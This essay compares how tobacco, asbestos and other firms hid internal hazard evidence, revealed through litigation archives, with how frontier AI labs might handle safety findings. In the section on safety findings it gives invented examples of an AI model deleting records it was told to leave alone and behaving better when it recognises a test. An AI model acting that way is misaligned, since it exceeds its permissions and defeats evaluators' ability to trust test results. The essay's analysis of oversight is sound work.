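# What the archives of corporate risk concealment imply for AI safety findings

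## How lawsuits turned company files into public archives

Corporate risk concealment is the practice of learning that a product harms people, or might, and hiding that from customers, regulators and the public. Most of what historians know about it comes from lawsuits. Five decades of American litigation have uncovered hundreds of millions of pages of once-secret business records, according to *INDRA*, a paper on searching such files with AI (Akselrad and Proctor, 2026). The records come from makers of cigarettes, chemicals, drugs, food, firearms and fossil fuels. Researchers use them to work out what a firm knew about a danger, when it knew, and what it did next.

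The same questions now arise about frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing the risks of AI development, notes that the job of verifying these systems' safety falls largely to the labs or to evaluators they hire. So the labs, like the cigarette makers before them, hold much of the internal hazard evidence about their products. Such evidence is anything a company learns, through research, monitoring or complaints, that suggests its product does or could do harm. It is unclear how far the likeness goes, because smoking was already killing people when the tobacco firms studied it, whereas many of the harms AI labs test for have not happened and may never happen.

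### How an internal memo becomes public

A small recent case shows how a lawsuit can make a company's files public. In the summer of 2021, an employee of Fleet Farm, a Midwestern retail chain that sells guns among other things, warned a compliance colleague that one customer had bought six pistols in just over a week. He asked whether the shop should stop selling to the man. Nobody replied, and Fleet Farm completed eleven more sales before federal agents identified the customer as a straw buyer, someone who buys guns on behalf of others. Minnesota's attorney general sued in 2022 and obtained the company's records. Fleet Farm agreed to release them under a settlement in February 2026, and the University of California, San Francisco put 694 documents online that August, five years after the employee's warning (UCSF, 2026).

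The tobacco companies fought the release of their files at every stage, and their Minnesota case best shows what those stages were. The state and a health insurer, Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota, sued them in 1994 to recover the cost of treating smokers. The Minnesota Court of Appeals later set out the sequence in *State ex rel. Humphrey v. Philip Morris Inc.* (2000).

The process begins with discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents to the other. The plaintiffs asked the American companies for more than 33 million pages. They also asked for the computer indices that the companies' lawyers had built to navigate those pages, because the pages would be of little use without an index. The companies fought this request up to the US Supreme Court, which declined to hear the case, and they handed over the factual parts of the indices in June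 1996.

When a court issues a protective order, documents produced in discovery stay confidential, and the opposing lawyers can't share them with the public. Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton (1999) describe in *Decades of Deceit* how tobacco firms had used such orders for years to stop one smoker's lawyers from passing documents to the next, so that every plaintiff had to start without them. All three represented Minnesota in its case against the industry and write as advocates, but they quote a 1988 memo in which a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds explained that the firm won by making its opponents spend all their money. The Minnesota judge also issued a protective order, in June 1995. It let either side mark documents confidential in good faith and set up a depository for everything the parties produced. The judge could later change the terms for good cause.

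Privilege was the harder obstacle. Attorney-client privilege lets a party withhold confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and a related doctrine protects lawyers' preparation for a lawsuit. The companies claimed one or the other for some 230,000 documents, more than a million pages. The plaintiffs invoked the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege when the client sought the advice to further a crime or fraud. The judge found that the companies' deliberate public denial of the health risks established a prima facie case, meaning there was enough evidence to proceed. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Tobacco Firms Must Turn Over More Documents*, he added that he had not concluded that anyone had committed a crime or fraud.

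The court could not read 230,000 withheld documents one at a time, so the judge adopted fourteen categories that the plaintiffs had proposed and required the parties to sort the documents into them. A special master, an outside reviewer who reports to the court, then read a random sample from each category. In February 1998 the special master recommended upholding the privilege claims in ten categories and rejecting them in four, which held about 39,000 documents. Those four included scientific reports on smoking and health, and research projects that industry lawyers had controlled. The special master found that some of the papers concerned "the creation of privilege shields to conceal possession of dangerous information". On these figures, roughly five in six of the withheld documents stayed withheld at that point, although people sometimes describe the tobacco archive as complete.

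The judge stripped privilege from two further batches of documents as a penalty. One was 1,114 documents that American Tobacco had refused to produce despite repeated orders. The other was 458 documents that the companies had filed under categories likely to stay secret, which were found by searching the companies' own lists for "nicotine" and "addiction". The special master checked a sample and could not attribute the misfiling to chance.

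The lawyers still held the papers, and Congress acted first to release them. Congressman Thomas Bliley subpoenaed the disputed files and posted them on the internet, according to the library's page on the *Congressman Bliley Philip Morris Collection*. The American companies then settled in May 1998, just before closing arguments. The settlement judgment lifted the protective orders from some documents and let the plaintiffs ask for the release of others. The judge granted that request in November, and the Court of Appeals upheld his decision in 2000. The 1995 order was written to outlast the case, so a settlement that covered only money could have left the files with the lawyers.

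The Minnesota settlement put the papers in depositories in Minnesota and in Guildford, England. The Master Settlement Agreement, which 46 states reached with the main companies the same year, required them to post the documents online and keep adding to them until 2010, as *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in China* recounts. In 2006 a federal judge who had found that the companies conspired to mislead the public ordered them to keep supplying documents to the Minnesota depository, as MPR News reported in *Tobacco companies must keep turning over documents to Minnesota* (2006).

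### The collections

The last step was to collect the files in a library, and the UCSF Industry Documents Library opened in 2002 to house those from the tobacco industry. It has since added files from other industries. The library holds over 26 million documents, according to Tasker's *UCSF Industry Documents Library 2025 Year in Review*, and Akselrad and Proctor put its size at about 150 million pages.

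Most of the library's documents concern tobacco. In 1994, the health researcher Stanton Glantz worked with the library to put about 10,000 pages from one company, Brown & Williamson, on the internet. Glantz writes in *UCSF Makes Internal Firearm Industry Documents Public* that the tobacco archive now holds 20 million documents. Many of the newer ones come from the e-cigarette maker Juul Labs, which had to open its files under settlements with several states. So far, 4.9 million documents have come from Juul. An opioid archive run jointly with Johns Hopkins University holds over 6 million more, and about four million documents from litigation against the drug maker Endo are due to be added to it.

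The chemical holdings are tiny by comparison. Subtracting tobacco and opioids from the library's total in Glantz (July 2024) leaves about 193,000 documents for chemicals, medicines, food and fossil fuels together. The chemical archive includes sets on benzene, talc and the weedkiller Roundup. For PFAS, a class of long-lasting industrial chemicals, it has one collection of only 39 documents and another of over 14,000 that 46 European journalists gathered, according to James's *Small but Mighty Collections from the UCSF Industry Documents Library*. Rob Bilott, the lawyer who sued DuPont and 3M over PFAS, also donated papers from his cases, according to *“Poison Papers” documents now at UCSF Library* (2025), a post from the university's programme on reproductive health and the environment (PRHE).

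ToxicDocs, a free database run by Columbia University and the City University of New York, covers asbestos and lead. It grew out of the working files of two historians, Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner. Lawyers had asked them for help, at first in suits over childhood lead poisoning, and many of the documents they collected came from discovery (Monforton, 2018). The site opened in 2018 with 20 million pages on six substances: asbestos, benzene, lead, silica, polyvinyl chloride and the insulating fluids known as PCBs. Undark reported that figure in *In ToxicDocs.org, a Treasure Trove of Industry Secrets* and said that millions more pages were on the way. Much of this material was already legally public because lawyers had introduced it in court, but Columbia News noted in *ToxicDocs Levels the Playing Field for Efforts to Prevent Toxic Exposures* that ordinary people could hardly get at it.

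Litigation is the main source of these documents, though leaks, hacks and freedom-of-information requests fill some gaps. Dong and Gagnon (2025), in *Unveiling chemical industry secrets*, found 18 peer-reviewed studies built on chemical companies' internal papers. Fifteen used documents first released through litigation and seven used leaked memos, with some overlap. An archive of this kind therefore covers firms that someone sued successfully enough to get settlement terms. Japan Tobacco was not party to the Master Settlement Agreement and had faced 24 lawsuits by 2008, compared with 3,329 for British American Tobacco by the end of 2007. *Analysis of a tobacco vector* lists the resulting lack of transparency among the company's advantages.

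The released files are also an imperfect record for other reasons. Tobacco companies destroyed documents, so *Tobacco industry issues management organizations*, a history of the industry's joint lobbying bodies, treats its findings as conservative. Some employees also wrote with future lawsuits in mind, a practice Akselrad and Proctor call "eavescasting", so a reassuring memo may have been meant for the plaintiff's lawyer who would one day read it. Eavescasting is mostly a reason to doubt self-serving memos, since an admission that hurt the company is more likely to be sincere.

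Readers of these documents are also biased, since people rarely go through millions of pages hoping to find that a company behaved well. The Consortium of the Center to End Corporate Harm (2026), in *Corporate Vectors of Chronic Disease*, values the documents as direct evidence of what industry workers knew and when. Its members, who include the library's director, also want governments to restrict the industries concerned, though that does not make them wrong about any particular memo.

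### What a safety finding is

At an AI lab, internal hazard evidence takes the form of a safety finding, which is a test result, an incident or a staff analysis that bears on whether a model is dangerous. Here is an invented example of each. A test result might be that a model, asked before its release to break into a mock company network, succeeded in four attempts out of ten. An incident might be that a model working on its own for a customer deleted records it had been told to leave alone, and the lab's staff then wrote up what went wrong. A staff analysis might be a researcher's memo arguing that the lab's test for deception misses most cases because the model behaves better when it recognises a test.

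*FMF Information Sharing* describes the kinds of safety information that the Frontier Model Forum's member labs exchange. These include ways round a model's safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and "capabilities of concern", for instance help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

Inside the lab, the people who ran the test or took the report see a finding first. If it could affect a launch, it probably goes next to the heads of the safety team and then to the executives who decide on release. Lawyers and press staff may read it before any of it appears in the system card, the report a lab publishes with a model to describe its tests and their results. The route may not be the same at every lab. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the labs' written policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found substantial differences as well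 as shared elements.

### Four ways to keep evidence from counting

At any point on that route, somebody can lose, soften or stop a finding. Ezell and Bucknall (2025), in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, use the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to classify how this happens, and they propose remedies. They distinguish four kinds of practice: influencing what research people do, controlling who sees it, shaping how credible it looks, and avoiding acknowledgement of the risk. Because the classification comes from industries with a bad record, it can guide what to look for at an AI lab, but it is not evidence that any lab does these things. A single act can fall into more than one category.

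Ezell and Bucknall call influence over research "information generation". For example, according to the Consortium, the sugar industry funded American research that blamed saturated fat for heart disease, which drew attention away from sugar. An AI lab could similarly draw attention away from other risks by funding studies of the risks it handles well. It could also choose not to run a test if it would rather not know the result.

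"Information visibility" is control over who sees a result, inside the company as well as outside. Tobacco companies exercised this control when they had lawyers run projects and then claimed privilege over them. The comparison with AI is weakest here, because a lab that learns its model can help someone design a pathogen has an excellent public-interest reason not to publish the details, while a cigarette maker had no such reason to withhold a cancer study. Secrecy by itself therefore proves little. A more telling sign is whether the lab told anyone outside, such as a regulator, that the finding existed.

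The third practice is to challenge evidence that is already public. When the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed a much lower limit for phosphine, a gas that kills insects in stored tobacco, the industry formed a group to oppose it. The group told officials that the proposal did not rest on "sound science" and hired a former agency scientist to publish an article playing down the danger. The agency dropped the new limit, though the Consortium's account does not establish that the article was the reason. The equivalent at an AI lab might be a campaign against an outside evaluator's methods, although some outside evaluations are poor and a lab that says so may be right.

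Avoiding acknowledgement is probably the hardest of the four to find in an archive, because a manager who never answers a warning leaves nothing to file. The Fleet Farm message became known because the employee put his question in writing and supported it with two federal sales forms. Later that year, the company used the same forms in staff training as "pretty obvious" examples of purchases that should have raised suspicion.

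## The tobacco documents

The tobacco companies put far more in writing than Fleet Farm did, including a good deal about how to avoid leaving written records. Their files cover roughly half a century and several competing firms, so a reader can often follow a piece of evidence from the laboratory to a lawyer's office, and sometimes to its destruction. Ciresi and colleagues published many of the most damaging memos. They had chosen these memos to prove fraud by the companies while representing Minnesota, so the selection contains little that helps the companies.

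### The promise of 1954 and what the scientists thought

On 4 January 1954, newspapers across the United States carried an advertisement headed "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". Every leading American cigarette maker except Liggett had signed it. Several studies had recently linked smoking to cancer, and the companies replied that they did not believe their products injured anyone. They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They also promised to fund research through a new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, with a reputable scientist in charge and advisers from outside the industry. The committee later became the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR).

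At least one of the signatories had reason to doubt its own denial. In 1953 Claude Teague, a scientist at R.J. Reynolds, surveyed the published research and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. Teague later told the company's outside lawyers that its legal department had advised against circulating the survey. He believed the general counsel, Henry Ramm, had wanted the copies collected and destroyed, though some survived.

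By 1958 most people in the industry's laboratories seem to have agreed with Teague. Three British scientists, at least one of them from British American Tobacco (BAT), toured the American companies that spring and asked how far people there accepted that smoking caused lung cancer. They reported that everyone they met accepted it except one man, who was not formally attached to any tobacco company. In 1962 Alan Rodgman of R.J. Reynolds described the evidence against cigarette smoke as "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side as "scant".

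Teague and, to a large extent, Rodgman were reviewing other scientists' work. In the 1950s the companies mainly hid their own experts' opinion that the evidence was convincing, while telling customers that it wasn't. Ciresi and colleagues argue that releasing Rodgman's early reports then would have had dramatic consequences. That is hard to test, though an admission from a manufacturer might well have carried more weight than another journal article. The scientific question was also less settled then than it looks now. Gladys Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, the federal judgment against the industry, dated the consensus that smoking causes disease to the 1964 US Surgeon General's report.

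After that report, the companies had much less excuse. Helmut Wakeham, head of research at Philip Morris, admired its "professional approach" and advised management to accept its findings for internal purposes and work on curing the problem. Meanwhile, the industry gave the public a pamphlet claiming the report had failed to establish cause and effect.

### Research stopped at home and moved abroad

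Wakeham also warned in 1964 that a failure to do medical research "could give rise to negligence charges". Most of the American companies did very little of this research. Brown & Williamson and American Tobacco never ran biological research of their own, according to the evidence Minnesota presented.

In 1967 R.J. Reynolds opened an animal laboratory known as the "mouse house", where scientists exposed mice, rats and other animals to smoke. In early tests on mice, they found "marked emphysema throughout the lungs". In 1970 the company abruptly closed the laboratory and fired 26 scientists. It later maintained that it did so for business reasons, but a memo in BAT's files gives a different explanation. According to the memo, the heads of the American companies had a "tacit agreement" not to do biological research in-house, and the president of Philip Morris had complained to his counterpart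 at Reynolds about a breach.

BAT's account of a conversation between two other companies is second-hand. But according to a Philip Morris document, a Reynolds scientist described the experiments at a meeting in December 1969, so Philip Morris knew about them shortly before the closure. Wakeham testified in 1997 that he had understood the companies would not study in-house the diseases listed in the Surgeon General's report. The special master who reviewed the privileged papers in Minnesota found that the plaintiffs had established the agreement "to a degree of probability" and that the companies had not rebutted it.

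Philip Morris could also use INBIFO, a laboratory it had bought in Cologne. One of its senior officers described Cologne as somewhere to do "some of the things which we are reluctant to do in this country". Another attraction was that the company could stop experiments there whenever it liked. Robert Seligman, the vice president for research, wrote that the firm had "gone to great pains to eliminate any written contact with INBIFO", and that written data would have to pass through a Swiss subsidiary.

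Minnesota's lawyers also found a handwritten note in the files of Thomas Osdene, a former director of research. It began with an instruction to ship all documents to Cologne. Phone and telex were acceptable because the telexes would be destroyed, and important letters should go to the writer's home, where he would "act on them and destroy". Osdene invoked his right against self-incrimination when the lawyers asked him about it. The ordinary reasons companies have for using foreign laboratories don't explain the need to eliminate written contact with INBIFO, which Philip Morris's own papers call its "center of excellence for biological research".

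*There is No Scope for Tobacco Funded Research in our Society*, a medical journal article, describes how the INBIFO laboratory exposed rats to two kinds of cigarette smoke: the smoke that a smoker inhales, and sidestream smoke, which drifts off the burning end and is much of what non-smokers breathe. The rats that breathed inhaled-type smoke had recovered by the next morning, while those that breathed sidestream smoke still had shaggy fur and wheezed. The laboratory would have had to triple the concentration of inhaled-type smoke to get a similar reaction. Ragnar Rylander, a Swedish professor whom Philip Morris paid $150,000 a year in fees and other compensation, discussed the damage to the rats' noses in a letter to Osdene. Pascal Diethelm and colleagues, who traced this work through the archive, concluded that INBIFO seemed to have published only a small part of its research.

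Some sensitive work did go on in America. At Philip Morris, Victor DeNoble showed that rats would press a lever to get nicotine, a standard sign that a drug is addictive, and the company made him withdraw a paper that a journal had accepted. William Dunn, another of its scientists, explained the lawyers' unease in a 1980 document, "The Nicotine Receptor Program". The traditional defence in court had been "We within the industry are ignorant of any relationship between smoking and disease", and biological research made that harder to maintain. Research that treated nicotine as a drug might also help the US Food and Drug Administration claim authority over cigarettes. Dunn wrote that the scientists could carry on, but "we must not be visible about it".

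Philip Morris dismissed DeNoble and ended the nicotine programme in the spring of 1984. That July Patrick Sirridge, a lawyer at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, sent the company's assistant general counsel, Fredric Newman, a review of DeNoble's papers. It concluded that such research "seems ill-advised from a litigation point of view". A later account by the same law firm suggests that the review prompted the dismissal, but concedes that nobody had found a document giving the reason. The review can't have prompted the dismissal, because it was sent afterwards, though the lawyers may well have given the same advice earlier.

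### Lawyers in charge of the science

David Hardy, also of Shook, Hardy & Bacon, warned Brown & Williamson's general counsel in a 1970 letter that if a plaintiff could show that a company's own staff believed smoking was dangerous, the effect on judge and jury "would undoubtedly be devastating to the defendant". Two British visitors had noticed the result of the lawyers' fear in 1964. They reported that a committee of senior lawyers controlled the American industry's approach to health and that its policy amounted to "don't take any chances".

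Lawsuits eventually opened the files, but the prospect of lawsuits was also a large part of why the companies had hidden the science.

CTR's ordinary grants went through a board of scientific advisers, but industry lawyers selected its "special projects". According to a Liggett document, CTR's scientific director reviewed each proposal. The ones he approved went ahead under CTR's name, and the ones he rejected became the lawyers' special projects. Ciresi and colleagues say that the industry meant to publish the approved projects because they would help in court and in public relations. The special projects included research that might produce evidence against cigarettes, and the companies claimed privilege over it. Defence counsel told the judge that special projects were simply ones the lawyers wanted to do without the director's approval.

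People inside the industry knew that CTR served to protect it. Alexander Spears, a senior scientist at Lorillard, told the company's president in 1974 that the industry had chosen its joint research for "public relations, political relations, position for litigation" and similar purposes. Addison Yeaman, who ran CTR in 1975, called it "the best and cheapest insurance the tobacco industry can buy". Yeaman had written in 1963, when he was Brown & Williamson's general counsel, that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug".

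The special master did not extend the fraud finding to the ordinary grants that the scientific board approved. But the board could only choose among the proposals that reached it. A Brown & Williamson document records that, under one CTR president, staff sent applications they considered "dangerous" to a law firm before the board saw them. Staff apparently held some indefinitely. The applications that caused the most concern included one to study hamsters inhaling smoke and another to study rats exposed to nicotine before birth.

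So the board's members could be honest and still produce a skewed programme. Something similar could happen at a frontier AI lab if the lab let outside evaluators judge freely but decided which models and records they saw.

Tobacco companies also used lawyers to hide research that scientists had already done. R.J. Reynolds claimed privilege over more than 2,500 reports by one scientist, Frank Colby, arguing that he had written them as a consultant to the legal department. When Minnesota's lawyers asked Colby whether he had done the work for the whole company, he replied, "It was channeled through the lawyers."

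R.J. Reynolds's description of a 1955 report by Rodgman was similarly misleading. The title page read "Lung Cancer - Smoking Studies" and mentioned no lawyer. Four decades later, the company listed the report for the court as confidential and prepared by a scientist at the legal department's request.

The special master concluded that lawyers doing scientific, administrative or public relations work were not giving legal advice, so privilege did not cover what they produced. The trial judge added that, in fairness, a company could not use favourable health research in its advertising and then claim privilege for unfavourable research.

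### Destroying the record

Some findings never became reports. In the mid-1960s, Jim Fredrickson of R.J. Reynolds was identifying nitrosamines, a group of carcinogens, in cigarette smoke. Someone at the company told him to leave the results in his laboratory notebooks and not to write a final report.

Where reports did exist, R.J. Reynolds discussed how to get rid of them. In a paper on the "invalidation" of research reports, the writer promised that staff would "promptly remove all such reports from our files" once defending lawsuits required it. The company could say that the authors had misinterpreted their data, or have them rewrite the objectionable parts.

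In January 1985, Kendrick Wells, a lawyer at Brown & Williamson, wrote in a memo for the file that he had marked certain biological studies as "deadwood". He had discussed with the head of research, Earl Kohnhorst, removing them and perhaps shipping them to BAT, the parent company in England. He advised that nobody make notes or lists. The memo is good evidence of a plan, but it does not establish that anyone carried it out.

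BAT's lawyers were more careful about appearances. At a 1986 meeting to prepare for lawsuits, Nick Cannar of the legal department said that the chairman, Patrick Sheehy, did not want the company to appear to have adopted a document destruction policy only once litigation became likely. Those present therefore decided against having one. Instead, the research centre would "spring clean" its loose papers, which could include destroying old drafts.

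A retention policy sets out which records a company keeps and when it destroys them. In *McCabe v British American Tobacco Australia Services* (2002), the Supreme Court of Victoria examined how BAT's Australian company had used one. Rolah McCabe, a smoker with lung cancer, sued the company, which had destroyed thousands of documents after another smoker's case ended and before hers began. Justice Geoffrey Eames found that the company had meant to keep the documents from future plaintiffs and that McCabe could no longer get a fair trial. He struck out the company's defence, and a jury awarded her A$700,000.

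The Court of Appeal reversed the decision that December. It disagreed with Eames about what the evidence proved, and it held that a company may destroy documents before a lawsuit begins unless it is attempting to pervert the course of justice or is in contempt of court. The reversal stood, though people often cite the first judgment as proof of what retention policies are for. The state of Victoria later made it a crime to destroy documents to keep them out of a likely future case.

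American law imposes a legal hold, the duty to stop destroying records once a lawsuit or investigation is expected. Soon after the federal government sued the tobacco industry in 1999, the court also ordered both sides to preserve anything relevant. Judge Kessler found in her 2004 *Memorandum Opinion* that Philip Morris kept deleting emails for at least two years after that. According to K&L Gates's summary of *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2004), she thought it "astounding" that employees had ignored both the order and the company's own retention policy. She fined the company and its parent $2.75 million and barred at least eleven employees from testifying.

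Philip Morris called the loss of the emails "inadvertent", according to the Convenience Store News article *Philip Morris Fined for Deleting E-Mails*. Judge Kessler declined to presume that the emails would have hurt the company, because nobody could know what was in them. The Minnesota judge had gone further with American Tobacco, which refused to hand over its health research. He told jurors they could assume the missing material was unfavourable, but the case settled before they reached a verdict.

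### The public line

In public, the companies argued that nobody had proved cigarettes unsafe. That was enough, so they mostly avoided claiming that cigarettes were safe. A 1969 Brown & Williamson planning paper contains the archive's best-known phrase for this approach, "Doubt is our product". On 1 May 1972, Fred Panzer, a public relations specialist at the Tobacco Institute, described the policy to the institute's president, Horace Kornegay, as a "holding strategy" that consisted of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". SourceWatch quotes this passage from Kessler's findings.

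In its 1983 advertising, R.J. Reynolds told readers that the link between smoking and lung cancer was "an open controversy". By then the tobacco companies were also arguing that everyone already knew about the risks and smokers had made their choice.

The two arguments do not fit together well, as Geoffrey Bible, chief executive of Philip Morris, showed at the Minnesota trial in March 1998. He testified that "everybody in the world believes smoking causes disease". Asked whether he believed it himself, he said he didn't know. He also said he didn't know whether smoking had killed anybody.

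Some people inside the companies wanted to admit the risks. In 1980 BAT's leadership received a proposal to admit that smoking was addictive and could cause lung cancer and other fatal diseases. BAT apparently did not adopt it because of "the severe constraint of the American legal position". Two years later a scientific consultant told BAT that the worldwide controversy its American colleagues liked to believe in did not really exist.

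### How the files came out

Outsiders did not expect to find much evidence of a cover-up. In 1992 the legal scholar Robert Rabin wrote that new lawsuits might uncover egregious evidence of one, but thought this unlikely. This was a reasonable guess at the time, because plaintiffs had been suing the tobacco industry for nearly forty years and had obtained only a small part of its files.

Two years later Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson, made public about 4,000 pages of the company's papers. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* devoted an issue to them in 1995. Jeffrey Wigand, the company's former head of research, spoke out soon afterward.

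Other plaintiffs learned from the leak what to ask for, and in the Minnesota case the tobacco companies then produced far more documents than they had before. Brown & Williamson, which had handed over 1,350 pages in all earlier litigation, produced more than four million. Philip Morris went from about 140,000 pages to more than six million, and BAT's British companies went from none to several million. The 1998 settlements kept these files open to the public.

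For decades, the public could see well under a tenth of one percent of the files that Brown & Williamson eventually had to produce. That gap is probably the archive's most useful warning for anyone studying a company from outside.

### The federal judgment and the companies' defence

The federal government brought its case under RICO, the racketeering law that Congress passed mainly to fight organised crime. It also tried to recover past medical costs, but Kessler dismissed those claims in 2000, according to a U.S. Department of Justice summary. She ruled on the rest in August 2006, in a 1,742-page opinion. In her overview, which Clear The Air has reprinted, she found "overwhelming evidence to support most of the Government's allegations".

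In finding 4034, quoted in the blog post *DOJ's RICO win against tobacco (2009)*, she concluded that over about fifty years the defendants had suppressed and terminated research and destroyed scientific reports. She also found that they had "repeatedly and intentionally" claimed privilege over many thousands of documents that did not qualify, to keep them from plaintiffs.

Her wording is more careful than most summaries of it. She attributed these acts to "different Defendants, at different times", rather than all of them to every company. She found fraud in most, but not all, of the areas the government had alleged. Liggett was not held liable, according to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*. The D.C. Circuit upheld most of her decision on appeal in *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2009).

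The companies' conduct during the case supports what she found about privilege. The UCSF library's *RICO Privilege Downgrades Collection* holds documents that the companies first withheld from the government and later produced. The court forced them to produce some, but they gave up many others voluntarily once the government challenged their privilege claims, which suggests they hadn't expected those claims to survive.

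Much of the companies' defence was about the law. Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005) first argued that the government had failed to meet specific requirements of RICO. Kessler rejected that argument, but an appeals court had ruled in 2005 that she could only prevent future violations and could not make the companies give up past profits. She therefore banned terms such as "light" and "mild" and required the companies to publish corrective statements. She wrote that she "unfortunately" could not impose the multibillion-dollar remedies the government wanted, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*.

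A better defence, which the companies made in Minnesota, was that the state's lawyers had "cherry-picked" the worst documents out of millions. This is a serious objection, since any large company's files will contain some foolish or sinister memos. But the special master noted that the companies did not dispute what the documents contained and did not produce files of their own to show that the selection was unrepresentative. R.J. Reynolds alone said that it had spent $90 million indexing its records for litigation, so the companies were very well placed to find such files if they existed, and their lawyers had every reason to look.

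### What this archive can and cannot show

Because so many rivals had to open their files, researchers can check one company's account against another's. Evidence for the agreement not to do biological research comes from BAT's papers, a Philip Morris document and the testimony of Philip Morris's head of research. With only one firm's files, it would be much harder to rule out that a memo's writer was mistaken or bitter.

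The archive is also unusually good evidence of intent. Historians normally have to infer a company's motives from its actions, but this archive records Panzer explaining the purpose of the industry's public statements to the man in charge of making them, nearly twenty years after the policy began.

The documents still need careful reading, because some of the most incriminating lines are not admissions. One paper from the privileged files contains the claim that CTR controlled its projects so tightly that damaging results could never come to light. That claim comes from a summary that includes the "anticipated plaintiff position", meaning what the industry expected its opponents to argue.

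The archive also can't easily show how common any practice was. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* searched for Philip Morris documents on nicotine addiction, and its first keywords returned more than 40,000 results. The paper selected documents mainly for relevance and novelty and left out repetitive material. That is a sensible way to reconstruct how a company's thinking changed, but it can't reveal what share of the company's scientists agreed or how often managers let bad news through. Studies that count outcomes, such as those comparing tobacco-funded reviews with independent ones, are better suited to that kind of question.

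The effect on smokers is harder still to establish. The documents prove that companies tried to create doubt, but they don't show how many people would have quit if the companies had told the truth in 1954. The record also thins after the settlements. *Keep it a secret* (Braznell, Laurence and colleagues, 2024) relies on 24 leaked documents to examine recent science at Philip Morris International.

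*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the tobacco case to argue for transparency about AI, but explicitly declines to suggest that AI companies share the cigarette makers' motives or incentives. At least one difference in incentives justifies that caution. In its 1980 paper, BAT complained that the industry was "unable to argue satisfactorily for its own continued existence", because every argument led back to whether smoking caused disease. No cigarette was safe, so an honest answer threatened the whole business. A frontier AI lab that finds a dangerous ability in a model can often retrain the model, restrict it or delay its release, so it has less to lose by admitting the problem. But a finding that no advanced model could be made safe would put the lab much closer to BAT's position.

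## The asbestos and lead documents

The files on asbestos and lead are patchier than the tobacco archive, and historians disagree more about what they prove. This is partly because asbestos causes several diseases, which scientists recognised at different times. By the early 1930s manufacturers knew about asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs caused by breathing the fibres. Researchers argued for another two decades about whether asbestos also caused lung cancer, and for longer about whether it caused mesothelioma, a cancer of the membrane around the lungs. A letter showing that a manufacturer knew about asbestosis may therefore prove very little about whether it knew of a cancer risk.

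### The Sumner Simpson papers

Sumner Simpson ran Raybestos-Manhattan, an American maker of asbestos products, from the 1930s until his death in the 1950s. He kept his personal files in the company vault, behind a combination lock. The Third Circuit recounted their later history in *Threadgill v. Armstrong World Industries Inc* (1991). In 1969 a box of the papers went to the office of his son William, who had also been president of the company. It sat in a closet there until 1974, when the company's director of environmental affairs took charge of it and told William Simpson that the papers were relevant to asbestos disease. In 1977 the box went to the company's lawyers after a plaintiff requested documents, and they had to hand over its contents. It held about 6,000 documents, mostly letters between Sumner Simpson and other people in the trade, especially Vandiver Brown, the chief lawyer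 at Johns-Manville, which mined asbestos and sold it to other manufacturers.

In September 1935 the editor of *Asbestos*, a trade magazine, asked Simpson whether she could print an article on how his company controlled dust. She reminded him that he had always asked her to publish nothing on asbestosis, "for certain obvious reasons". Simpson forwarded her letter to Brown and commented that "the less said about asbestosis, the better off we are". Brown agreed, but he wanted any article the magazine eventually printed to use American data, because the disease seemed milder in North America than in England or South Africa.

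Simpson also wrote that they should say nothing "until our survey is complete", and one federal judge thought he might only have meant that the companies should wait for American evidence. That reading is plausible for 1935 but less so for 1941, when Brown told Simpson he expected the editor to drop a review of a book that apparently linked asbestos to lung disease. An opinion on the Illinois Courts website also describes evidence that the companies kept articles on the dangers out of the magazine until 1969.

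Other records show what the two firms already knew. In *Fischer v. Johns-Manville Corp* (1986), the Supreme Court of New Jersey quoted the minutes of their December 1933 meeting, which recorded that "our past policy of keeping this matter confidential is to be pursued". A month earlier, Johns-Manville's board had authorised its president to settle claims from sick workers. A trial exhibit, *Early Compensation Claims Filed Against Raybestos-Manhattan/Raymark*, lists one claim against Raybestos from 1933 and fourteen from 1939 alone, nearly all for asbestosis.

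The companies could not have hidden asbestosis from scientists, and they made little effort to. British trade magazines had covered it, and between 1936 and 1941 an industry health foundation sent Johns-Manville digests of eleven papers on the hazard. But the workers didn't hear about it. James Fischer, the plaintiff in the New Jersey case, bagged and ground asbestos from 1938 without any warning from his employer or its suppliers.

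### Gardner's mice

Brown also arranged research that the companies would control. In November 1936 he wrote to Leroy Gardner, a pathologist who ran the Saranac Laboratory in upstate New York, about experiments in which animals would breathe asbestos dust. Nine companies signed an agreement to pay for them, at an expected $5,000 a year for three years. Under Brown's terms, the results would be "the property of those who are advancing the required funds". The sponsors would decide whether to publish them, how much and in what form, and Gardner would submit any manuscript for their approval. Gardner accepted three days later. The Illinois Appellate Court reproduced much of the correspondence in *Rodarmel v. Pneumo Abex, L.L.C.* (2011).

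The sponsors wanted to know about asbestosis, and the experiments weren't designed to look for cancer. But in February 1943 Gardner reported to Brown that about 82% of one group of mice had developed lung tumours after breathing long asbestos fibres for 15 to 24 months. The group had only eleven mice, and Gardner's figures are slightly inconsistent on whether eight or nine had tumours. Among 143 mice that had breathed other dusts for roughly two years, the rate was about 19%.

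Gardner called this "suggestive but not conclusive". His mice came from different strains, some of them prone to cancer, and he had no unexposed mice of the same strain for comparison. He told Brown that the question needed its own study and that the current report should leave cancer out. He then asked the National Cancer Institute for $10,000 to run that study, with 500 mice breathing asbestos, 500 quartz dust and 500 ordinary air. The institute's advisers turned him down in January 1944. Their expert on lung cancer in mice said the existing result "doesn't mean anything", but added that asbestos workers should be protected from dust anyway.

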